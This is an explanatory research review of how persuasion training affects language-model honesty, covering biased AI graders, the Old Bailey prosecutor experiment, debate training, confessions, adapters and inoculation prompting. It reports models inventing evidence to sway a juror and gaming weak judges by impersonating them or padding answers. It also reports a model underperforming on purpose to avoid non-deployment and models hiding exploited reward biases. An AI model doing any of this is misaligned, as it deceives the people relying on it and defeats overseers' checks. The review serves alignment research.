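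Differences like this can reverse a result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two AI graders scored it about 12 points lower because they graded Gemma's answers much less accurately. Applying the same correction to both models made the error larger. Researchers should therefore have people check a sample of claims from each of the five arms and estimate the grader's error rates for each arm separately. They could also show the grader one claim at a time, in random order, to hide which arm each claim came from.

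Adding more graders helps less than it seems to, because they make the same mistakes. If n graders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent graders:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested graders that choose the better of two responses. The errors of ten open-weight graders (five models with two prompts each) had a correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each over 90% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would.

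A grader can share the debater's errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers themselves. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that looking for contradictions won't catch these errors if both models are consistently wrong. A closed file avoids part of the problem, since the grader can look up a claim instead of relying on what it learned in training. Planting known errors in every arm, as *DeepFact* did in its reports, would show how many the grader still misses.

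### What a good score can hide

Leaving out unfavorable evidence doesn't lower a speech's accuracy score, so a speech for the false side can omit a confession in the case file and still score 100%. Researchers can measure the effect of such omissions separately by comparing judges who read only the speech with judges who read the whole file.

Padding can also hide errors, because adding safe, irrelevant facts, such as the day of the week of the theft, can raise a model's accuracy. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), removing irrelevant claims lowered the scores of methods that produce long answers by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on another test. The long neutral arm only partly solves this, because a neutral writer and an advocate may pad their answers differently. Graders should therefore leave out irrelevant claims in every arm.

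Many questions that people ask models to argue about have no settled answer. Researchers can't score the judge's verdict on whether taxes are too high, but they can still check the facts and inferences in a speech about taxes. They can also measure the stance cost, because it averages over both sides and doesn't depend on which one is true. They can measure verdict drift as well, though it doesn't show whether the model's later answer was better or worse.

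Finally, the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Keramati and colleagues warn that both their grades and their confidence measure could reflect justifications that the model made up afterwards. A validity score therefore measures only the written argument. A truth probe is a poor way to find out what produced the answer, since many probes fail to distinguish truth from instruction-following. Changing the evidence is a more direct test. Suppose the model cites the confession and the record of the cash in Pell's file as its reasons. If the researchers remove both items, its estimate of her guilt should rise. If the estimate stays the same, those reasons probably did not determine its answer.

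## What does rewarding a model for winning do to its honesty?

Most of the models discussed so far argued a side because a prompt told them to. A developer can also train a model to win arguments by rewarding it for persuading a listener. When nobody could challenge its claims, a model trained this way usually made up more facts, even when instructed to be honest. In an experiment on maths problems, training against an opponent kept the model's answers accurate for much longer, although the opponent also learned some dishonest behaviour.

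### Rewarding a prosecutor for persuading a juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models to prosecute criminal cases. The 1,221 cases come from trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so a checker can compare every factual claim against that list.

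A Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters plays the prosecutor and makes three speeches. After each one, a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, replies as the juror and gives its probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 0.5. A stubborn juror starts at 0.1, with instructions to demand overwhelming proof. The prosecutor's reward for the whole case is:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f

Here μ₀ is the juror's starting probability, μ₃ is its probability after the third speech, and f is a score for following the required format. This is an outcome-only reward because, apart from f, it depends only on how far the juror's probability moved. It does not depend on whether the defendant is guilty or whether the speeches are accurate.

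The prompt tells the prosecutor, "Be honest about what you present." But there is no defence lawyer, which makes the set-up a consultancy, and the juror is unusually trusting because its instructions describe any evidence the prosecutor reveals as "always true".

To learn how the prosecutor persuaded the juror, the researchers listed 42 strategies and had Qwen3.5 check each transcript for them. They accept 31, including logical argument but also appeals to fear and time pressure. The other 11, which they call misaligned, include inventing evidence, distorting real evidence, misstating the burden of proof and dictating what the juror should believe. The count of fabrications is fairly conservative, because a claim is included only if it adds a specific fact, such as a named witness or a document, that appears nowhere in the evidence or the case summary.

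Before training, Qwen3-4B raised the stubborn juror's probability of guilt by an average of 0.49. After 100 training steps, the average increase was 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.9. For Qwen3-8B, the increase grew from 0.37 to 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six, and the number of different misaligned strategies per case rose by more than 25%.

In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first speech, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and complained that there was no eyewitness and no confession. The trained Qwen3-4B, acting as prosecutor, noted this gap in its reasoning and invented evidence to fill it. Its second speech cited a note in one defendant's handwriting that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also described surveillance video from a pub, which could not have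 existed because the trial was held no later than 1913. By complaining, the juror had in effect told the prosecutor what to invent, which may be why the stubborn juror led to more fabrication. By the end of training, nearly every case argued before the stubborn juror contained fabrication, compared with 73% of those argued before the neutral one.

The test cases were the same before and after training, so the juror's extra confidence came entirely from the speeches. By the end, its average probability of guilt was 0.96. The theory behind the experiment suggests how odd this is. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, describe Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender chooses what to reveal to a listener who updates rationally and knows how the sender chooses. However cleverly the sender selects, the listener's average belief afterwards must equal the starting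 belief:

E[μ] = μ₀

If one defendant in ten were guilty, a prosecutor could make the juror surer about some defendants only by making it less sure about others. But the starting value of 0.1 in the Old Bailey cases represents a presumption of innocence, and most of the defendants may have been guilty, so the formula doesn't prove the juror wrong. The theory also assumes that the sender, here the prosecutor, can't lie about what it reveals, and Wei and colleagues gave the juror that assumption without enforcing it on the prosecutor.

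After training, both models also fabricated substantially more on two tasks they hadn't trained on, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. The researchers took these tasks from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient about energy levels.

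### Which strategies earned the reward

Wei and colleagues also compared 8,800 conversations to see which strategies were linked to a higher final probability of guilt. Some cases are easier to prosecute than others, and some prompts and models are more persuasive, so they subtracted both effects before calculating the correlations. Distorting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly linked to success. Logical argument and anchoring, which means giving the juror an early reference point, were also linked to success.

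Honest persuasion could therefore also earn a high reward, but the reward did not favor it over dishonest persuasion. These are correlations, so a strategy may have looked effective because it often appeared alongside something else that worked.

The results may also exaggerate how well lying works on people. A juror that has to treat all evidence as true can't discount an invented confession, so inventing one is an especially good way to win. In the earlier political experiments, by contrast, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

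### Does the model know it is making things up?

A model that invents a note may know that the note isn't in the file, or it may have lost track of what the file contains. Wei and colleagues call the first deception and the second hallucination. To tell them apart, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at each of three points in training: the start, step 50 and step 100. They then asked the model at each stage whether the claims were true, in two ways:

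- **Outside the role:** the model sees the case and the evidence, then judges the claim.
- **Inside the role:** the model sees its conversation with the juror up to just before the fabrication. The judge then interrupts with a question about the claim, which the model has to answer truthfully for the court record.

The models accepted more of the fabrications inside the role than outside it. They also accepted more as training went on, even though the fabrications from later in training were easier to spot. The researchers conclude that models sometimes fabricate because they don't recognise that they are doing it, and that the pressure of the role makes this worse.

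That conclusion is plausible, but a prosecutor that calls its own invention true when the judge asks may be mistaken or may still be trying to win, and the test can't fully separate the two. The model's answers outside the role are better evidence of what it can recognise. Every claim in the test was also false, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would look worse at spotting fabrications. Adding real evidence to the test would show whether the models had become worse at telling real evidence from fabrications or only more likely to answer "true".

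### Four remedies and what they cost

The researchers first tried a longer prompt that defined all 42 strategies and banned the 11 misaligned ones. They then added fine-tuning on 614 example conversations in which the audit had found no misaligned strategy. Either the model itself or GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, had written these conversations.

Both remedies helped at first, but much of the benefit disappeared once the model trained on the outcome-only reward. In one case, Qwen3-4B wrote "No false claims or misrepresentation" in its reasoning, then quoted an invented letter in its speech. The models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained better behaved than the others.

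The third remedy subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the audit found. The stubborn juror's belief can shift by at most 0.9, so using three misaligned strategies would cancel the reward for even the largest possible shift. The table shows how the remedies changed the number of misaligned strategies per case and, where the researchers report it, the juror's shift in belief.

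| Remedy | Measured | Misaligned strategies, 4B | Misaligned strategies, 8B | Belief shift, 4B | Belief shift, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | Before reward training | −6.2% | −13.8% | – | – |
| Rules and the model's own demonstrations | Before reward training | −19.2% | −27.2% | – | – |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | Before reward training | −45.1% | −16.4% | – | – |
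| Rules and penalty | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Rules, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and penalty | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

With the outcome-only reward and the basic prompt, the belief shift grew by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. With the penalty, the models therefore missed much of the possible gain in persuasion, though some of that gain had come from invented evidence.

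The combination probably did best because each part makes up for a weakness in the others. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already tries. A model trained with the penalty alone learns what to avoid but may rarely produce a good honest argument. The demonstrations supply such arguments, and the penalty keeps the model from abandoning them for something easier. Demonstrations the model wrote itself added little by the end of training, perhaps because they taught it nothing new.

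The combined training brought both small models to about the same trade-off between persuasion and misconduct as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed a similar pattern. In the case of the sailor's clothes, a Qwen3-4B model with this training relied on the real evidence and invented no note or video, and the juror's probability of guilt still reached 0.82 after two speeches. The speeches left out the testimony of one defendant's wife that she had carried the bag herself, but the rules allow this kind of one-sided selection.

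The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. This may be partly because it applied only once per strategy, so after the model invented one fact in a case, inventing more didn't increase the penalty. Penalizing each fabricated claim might work better.

Qwen3.5 also played the juror, applied the penalties and graded the results, so a model could have learned to hide its misconduct from that one auditor. This is less of a worry because PhD students agreed with 95% of the audit's verdicts on 30 transcripts, some of them from models trained with the penalty. They didn't check any transcripts from the models trained on the outcome-only reward, but inventions like the pub video are easy to recognize.

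Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded honesty differently, by measuring how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth. They report 77.6% less deception than in other instruction-tuned models. A reward like this could also discourage misleading selection, which a list of banned strategies misses. But it would poorly suit a prosecutor, whose job includes selecting evidence.

The fourth remedy trained the model to recognise fabrications while it was learning to persuade. The model became nearly perfect at spotting them but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misconduct without making the model much better at spotting fabrications. Even if hallucination explains some of the invented evidence, teaching the model to recognise fabrications was not enough to stop it from producing them.

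### Training for sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o mini chose between them while playing 20 different characters. They then fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the characters preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

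The models had instructions to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. GPT-4o then checked the campaign messages and news posts for figures that weren't in the source, and the sales pitches for unfair or deceptive marketing. The table gives the percentage of texts with each fault.

| Fault | Model | Before training | Trained on preferred texts | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
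| Deceptive sales pitch | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Deceptive sales pitch | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Invented figures, campaign message | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Invented figures, campaign message | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Invented figures, news post | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Invented figures, news post | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Most of the faults became more common, but by much less than the paper's headline figures suggest. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's news posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two different ways of training Llama. The increase in sales means that simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's about 56% of the time. Real people also preferred pitches from a trained Llama, in 56.2% of 925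 choices.

Some of the harm also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters with simple profiles of age, sex, education and income, invented figures in campaign messages did not increase on average. In news posts they became less common in three of the four combinations of model and method. Deceptive pitches and populist language still increased.

Training made Llama's news posts more popular while reducing the number with invented figures, so rewarding a model for winning doesn't force it to lie. It makes lying more likely when lying is an easy way to win, and a short round of fine-tuning on preferred texts may encourage lying much less than the reinforcement learning in the Old Bailey experiment did. Using a reward model to select a model's most persuasive replies also had a small effect on accuracy in the UK political experiments.

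### Training with an opponent

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent could keep a model honest during such training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

The Google DeepMind researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. In the baseline, the model writes a solution in the role of Alice, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether the final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times, and Alice's reward is r, the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, a second copy of the model, called Bob, criticises the solution before the judge votes, and his reward is 1 − r. Training updates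 the one model that plays both roles, while the judge stays fixed. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, not to calculate either reward.

In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or Bob, declare problems flawed, and use an authoritative tone. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained this impersonation. The judge became more superficial, and its answers shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

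With Bob as a critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline was 72.6%, and a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them.

The two-point gain is modest. The lasting accuracy matters more, because on tasks without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Slower training may explain part of this stability, since the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and devoted only half of each batch to Alice's solutions. Slower training is less likely to explain the higher peak.

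The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Alice fooled this judge faster in the baseline. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice reply to him helped more. With her reply, accuracy almost matched that of debate with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from further rounds of argument, but they didn't train their critics to win. A critic trained to win has more reason to bluff, so a reply may be more useful.

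Against the weak judge, Bob regularly bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. Without a word limit, he soon won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. The researchers think debate training leads players to fool the judge unless something restrains them. In their experiments, limits of 50 to 150 words restrained the players but also left Bob less room to explain a subtle error.

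Training turned Bob into much the same nitpicking critic whichever instructions he was given. One prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, while another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. The reward overrode the request for honesty, as it did with the Old Bailey prosecutor.

### Why the opponent helped

The experiments differ in what they rewarded and in who could challenge a false claim.

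| Training | What earned the reward | Who could contest a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Old Bailey prosecutor | Raising the juror's belief in guilt | Nobody |
| Sales, votes and likes | Being preferred to another version | Nobody, as neither version replied to the other |
| Maths, no critic | A judge's verdict that the answer is correct | Only the judge |
| Maths, with critic | The same | A critic with a reward for finding errors |

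Models can compete without being able to challenge each other's claims. In El and Zou's experiment, models wrote texts that competed for an audience, but none could point out that another had invented a figure. Kenton and colleagues tried a similar setup, in which the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one. Alice learned to exploit this setup faster than the ordinary baseline.

Alice was also free to choose her answer, which matters at least as much. When the researchers told her to give wrong answers, training taught her to ignore the instruction, probably because a correct solution is easier to defend. When the evidence was weak, the prosecutor could not earn a reward by arguing for acquittal instead, so making things up was one of the few ways left to win.

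The debate result is therefore weaker evidence about assigned stances than it first appears. An earlier experiment, described in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, is more relevant. Its debaters had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and training them still made the judge more accurate. But the judge could become more accurate even if the debaters fabricated more, as long as their opponents caught them.

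A direct test would add a defence lawyer to the Old Bailey courtroom, with access to the same evidence and a reward for lowering the juror's belief in guilt. The lawyer could point out that the handwritten note isn't in the file. The juror would need new instructions, because its current ones require it to believe in the note. It would also need some way to check the file itself, because a lawyer with Bob's training might invent evidence too.

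## Can a model be trained to argue a side and still report the truth?

Penalties made the Old Bailey prosecutor less dishonest, but a trustworthy advocate needs more than that. It would have to meet four requirements:

1. It argues the assigned side well, whichever side that is.
2. It fabricates nothing in the argument.
3. It answers honestly when someone asks it out of role, both about the question and about its own speech.
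4. Its habits as an advocate don't spread to its ordinary answers.

A model can easily meet some of these requirements by failing others. For example, it can avoid inventing evidence by refusing to write the speech, or it may argue very well by inventing evidence freely. The first requirement also has to cover both sides, because Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they already favoured.

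Three training methods could help. Researchers have mostly tested them on related problems, such as cheating on programming tests, and none of the experiments measured all four requirements together.

### A separate reward for admitting faults

The first method trains a model to report on its own answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a "confession" that lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. The main answer keeps its reward even if the model admits that it cheated.

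To see why the two rewards have to be separate, suppose a prosecutor model cites a camera that doesn't exist and earns one point for winning. It earns a second point if a judge accepts its report on whether it made the camera up. The judge accepts 90% of honest admissions and 50% of false denials.

| Rule | Expected points for admitting | Expected points for denying |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
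| Admitting forfeits the point for winning | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

When the rewards are separate, a model scores higher by being honest as long as the judge accepts admissions more often than denials, even if the judge is fairly easy to fool. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this condition will usually hold. A model that has cheated can point to the evidence, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

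In an OpenAI test, a deliberately weak judge scored both a model's answers and its confessions, in which the model reported whether it had followed the instructions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge became worse at catching broken instructions, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

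Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This seems to be a share of all responses, not only those in which it broke an instruction. If so, the model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of its responses, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

According to OpenAI, almost all the misses came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. Wei and colleagues found that their prosecutors often treated evidence they had invented as real, especially when they were questioned mid-trial. This seriously limits how useful confessions are for an advocate, because even an honest confession will leave out an invention, such as the camera, that the model takes to be real.

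The format could also miss the invented camera for a simpler reason. A confession covers whether the model followed its instructions, and a speech with an invented camera still follows the instruction to argue that Pell is guilty. The confession would reveal the invention only if it listed sticking to the file as an implicit instruction. Barak and colleagues warn more generally that a model may confess honestly to what the developers ask about but not to faults they didn't think of.

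Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. When it had misbehaved, training usually made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective. The exception was a test in which the model underperformed on purpose because it had read in a note that the developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly give the reason.

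OpenAI didn't test confessions on assigned stances. Confessions address the half of the third requirement that concerns the model's own speech, but they don't give a verdict on Pell. They also don't directly address the second requirement, because the model is still rewarded for a fabrication that wins. If a developer penalised every fabrication the model admits, the two rewards would be linked again and the model would benefit from denying what it made up. The penalty has to be based on something else, such as a checker's comparison of the speech with the file.

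### Putting the honest reporter in a switchable part

Confession training changes the same weights that produce the main answer, so it could affect ordinary answers too. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training the honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch on and off. The model answers with the adapter off. The developer then switches the adapter on, and the model reviews its answer and marks it pass or fail.

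They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. One bias favoured answers that mention the populations of countries. An outside reviewer has no reason to object to a population figure, so a good detection rate suggests the reporter is using what the model itself has learned.

| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
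|---|---|---|
| The same model, adapter off | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The same model, adapter on | 96.6% | 95.3% |

These results are slightly inflated, because the researchers tried two to four review prompts for each version and reported the best result. They also trained each version only once. They didn't test assigned stances, though they generated training examples for 11 kinds of fault, including fabricated statistics.

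Dietz and colleagues didn't try the reverse arrangement, with the advocate in the adapter and the honest model underneath, but it might work better for advocates. Switching the adapter off would restore the original weights exactly, so the training could not affect ordinary answers, which would meet the fourth requirement. It would also help with the third if the user asked about Pell in a new conversation. The product would still have to detect when a user wants an advocate, which is easy for "write the closing speech" and much harder for "help me convince my sister".

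### One model in two opposite roles

A second approach trains the same model both to be honest and to mislead, and relies on the prompt to keep the roles apart. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with models from the GPT-4 family and school maths problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions. A much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct. Training alternated between two steps:

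1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using known answers.
2. The prover received a "helpful" or "sneaky" role at random. The helpful role earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky role for incorrect ones that did.

The verifier's next round of training included the sneaky solutions, so the same trick stopped working and the prover had to find another.

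Of the roles in these experiments, the sneaky one is closest to arguing an assigned false side, but it can't meet the second requirement. A solution with a wrong answer must contain a mistake, and the reward encouraged mistakes that were hard to see. In an early round, for example, a sneaky solution multiplied 9 by 5 and got 36. Later mistakes were subtler, and people with limited time caught fewer of them, although the researchers say that this part of the study had design flaws. A prosecutor can argue honestly by selecting true facts, so a version for advocates would have to reward the second role for being both persuasive and accurate.

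The main purpose of the training was to make the helpful solutions easy to check, and it succeeded, but with a smaller gain in accuracy. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that a prover trained only to get correct answers became more accurate, but people made nearly twice as many errors when they checked its work. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to check as before training, but its accuracy rose only half as much.

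The experiment also contains a possible case of one role damaging the other. Late in each round, the helpful prover became less accurate, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this may be because it shared its weights with the sneaky one. But the reward could also explain it. Let V′ be how far a solution's score from the verifier exceeded the average for its group. The helpful role's reward was:

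- V′ for a correct solution with an above-average score
- −V′ for an incorrect solution with an above-average score
- −1 for any solution with an average or lower score

A wrong solution with a V′ of 0.4 therefore lost 0.4 points, while a correct but unconvincing one lost a full point. This could push the prover towards wrong but convincing solutions even in the helpful role. Training a prover with this reward only in the helpful role would show which explanation is right.

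Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. They first trained a solver to get correct answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote each solution so that a small verifier could check it. The translator was required to keep the solver's answer and did so 99.8% of the time. Accuracy was 57.0% for the solver alone, 56.9% with the translator, and 22.3% for a single prover trained with roughly the method Kirchner and colleagues used.

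The 22.3% is probably not a fair measure of the older method. That prover wrote its proof without reasoning first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge this may have been a main cause of its low score. They also used fairly old, small models and didn't ask people whether the new proofs were easier to check.

For advocacy, the useful idea is to settle the honest answer before anyone writes a speech. One model could estimate the chance that Pell is guilty and save the estimate before a second model writes the prosecution's case, so the speech couldn't affect the estimate. Kim and Lee's translator argues for someone else's answer, but their reward discouraged it from being too convincing when that answer was wrong. The reward would therefore need changes to produce a good advocate for a false side.

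### Staying accurate in any role

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, gave a model many roles with the same goal, whereas the provers had a different goal in each role. During training, each maths problem came with a random persona in the system prompt, and the model was rewarded for a correct answer whichever persona it was given. They then tested the model with 16 personas on MATH500, which has harder problems than the training set, and separately measured how consistently it stayed in character.

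| Training | Accuracy, worst persona | Accuracy, best persona | Role-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 3.19 |
| Rewarded for correct answers, no personas | 34.0% | 49.6% | 3.06 |
| Rewarded for correct answers, random personas | 41.0% | 48.6% | 3.41 |

Training with personas mostly helped the worst ones, and it didn't make the model worse at role-play. The researchers' theory explains why. If a model is right a share μ of the time with some persona, then ideal training with this kind of reward raises its accuracy to:

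A = kμ / (kμ + 1 − μ)

k is greater than 1 and grows as training favours correct answers more strongly. If k is 4, a persona that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 80%, and one that starts at 30% rises to 63%, so the weaker persona starts to catch up. But a persona that starts at 0% stays there, because the model never produces a correct answer for the reward to reinforce. An advocate that never writes an honest speech for the false side would have the same problem, so it would first need examples of such speeches, like the Old Bailey prosecutor.

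This result is encouraging for honesty across roles, but it concerns accuracy in maths, and none of the personas had a side to argue. Playing a carpenter never requires a wrong answer, whereas rewarding the correct conclusion would penalize a model for arguing a false side it was assigned. The natural adaptation is to reward accurate claims in every role and let the prompt determine the conclusion, which would address the first two requirements together.

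### Asking for the fault during training

The third method, inoculation prompting, is for training data that teach something useful along with something harmful. Suppose a developer has thousands of forceful closing speeches, many with invented evidence, and wants a model to learn the force without the inventions. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the harmful part, such as "Invent evidence if you need it", and leaves it out when people use the model.

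In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. They argue that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so there is less need for training to change how the model behaves in general.

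The method can also limit emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit leads to wider misbehaviour. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour in three experiments, but the models kept the narrow habits, such as writing insecure code. When a model is trained to argue a side, a prompt that asks for general malice might stop dishonesty from spreading to its ordinary answers but leave invented evidence in its speeches. The prompt would probably have to ask for invented evidence specifically to remove that too.

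The closest test of persuasion is in *Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), a separate paper with the same main title. They trained a small Qwen model on persuasive but abusive replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's opinions. Asking for "a very mean and disrespectful response" during training made the finished model less abusive and slightly more persuasive, though the AI judge may have rated its replies as more persuasive just because they were politer. The researchers didn't measure truthfulness or assign the model a side.

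The method has several weaknesses that matter for advocates:

- Small changes in wording can spoil it. To stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong maths, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well in training, but the same sentence with "Respond" was much less effective.
- The fault can return when someone asks for it. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour.
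- Both papers used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work in which the method gave only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning, the kind of training that made the Old Bailey prosecutor dishonest.

The same paper also reports that sentences resembling the training instruction can trigger the bad behaviour even when they mean the opposite. If this applied to advocacy, a user who wrote "Do not invent evidence" could get more invented evidence.

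*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) offers a partial remedy by adding a small set of clean examples, in varied contexts, to show the model that it should keep the useful behaviour without the harmful one. This reduced the unwanted behaviour substantially and preserved more of the useful behaviour than ordinary inoculation did. For a model trained to argue a side, the clean examples would be honest speeches for both sides. Inoculation mainly addresses the fourth requirement. It could also help with the second if the prompt names fabrication, but it doesn't teach a model to report on its speech.

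### An experiment with all four requirements

A test of all four could combine the Old Bailey training with the closed files and known answers of the five-arm experiment. The model would argue a randomly assigned side in each case, so that it defended the false side about half the time. The researchers would start from one model and train several versions of it:

| Version | Training |
|---|---|
| Original | None |
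| Neutral control | Writing balanced case summaries, for as many steps as the advocates train |
| Persuasion only | A reward for moving the juror |
| Inoculated | The same reward, with training prompts that permit invented evidence |
| Penalty | The same reward, minus a penalty for each fabricated claim |
| Penalty and report | The same, plus a separate reward for an accurate report on the speech |
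| Adapter | The same as "penalty and report", with all the training in a switchable adapter |

The neutral control matters because any further training can make a model's ordinary answers worse. Training a model to argue a side would count as spreading the advocate's habits only if it harmed those answers more than the control's training did.

To test the first requirement, judges who took no part in training would read speeches for each side, and the researchers would measure how far the judges' opinions moved. Refusals would count as failures. To test the second, a checker would compare every claim with the file. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) distinguishes qualities that may improve with a role, such as expert reasoning, from forms of reliability that should be the same in every role, such as not adding unsupported details.

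It takes many speeches to show that a model rarely fabricates. If a model fabricates nothing in n independent speeches, its true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A model with no fabrications in 30 speeches could therefore still fabricate in one speech out of ten, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 speeches with no fabrications.

For the third requirement, the researchers would ask the model for its verdict, for a report on its speech, and for which individual claims the file supports. The claims should include both real evidence and fabrications that look like it. When Wei and colleagues trained models to spot fabrications, the real evidence averaged about 33 words per item and the fabrications about 10, so a model could have passed by judging length. They added real items with one detail changed and true items reworded, which would work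 equally well as a test.

The model should answer these questions twice, once right after the speech and once in a new conversation that contains only the file. If it answers poorly only after the speech, that would suggest that the text of the speech is influencing it, as in the experiments on verdict drift. Poor answers in both conversations would suggest that training has changed the model itself, just as character training changed models more than prompting did in the work of Sturgeon and colleagues.

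Testing the fourth requirement takes ordinary factual questions and requests for advice, with no role in the prompt. It also takes requests that resemble advocacy but aren't, such as one for a barrister's neutral opinion of a case, because unwanted habits seem most likely to return there. Some prompts should include "Do not invent evidence", to check whether the warning backfires. The researchers should repeat the whole test on campaign messages and hostile reviews, since a model could learn to be honest only when it argues court cases.

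They should also set a pass mark for each requirement in advance and report the four results separately, because in an average, a high score for the speech could offset a low score for inventing a camera.
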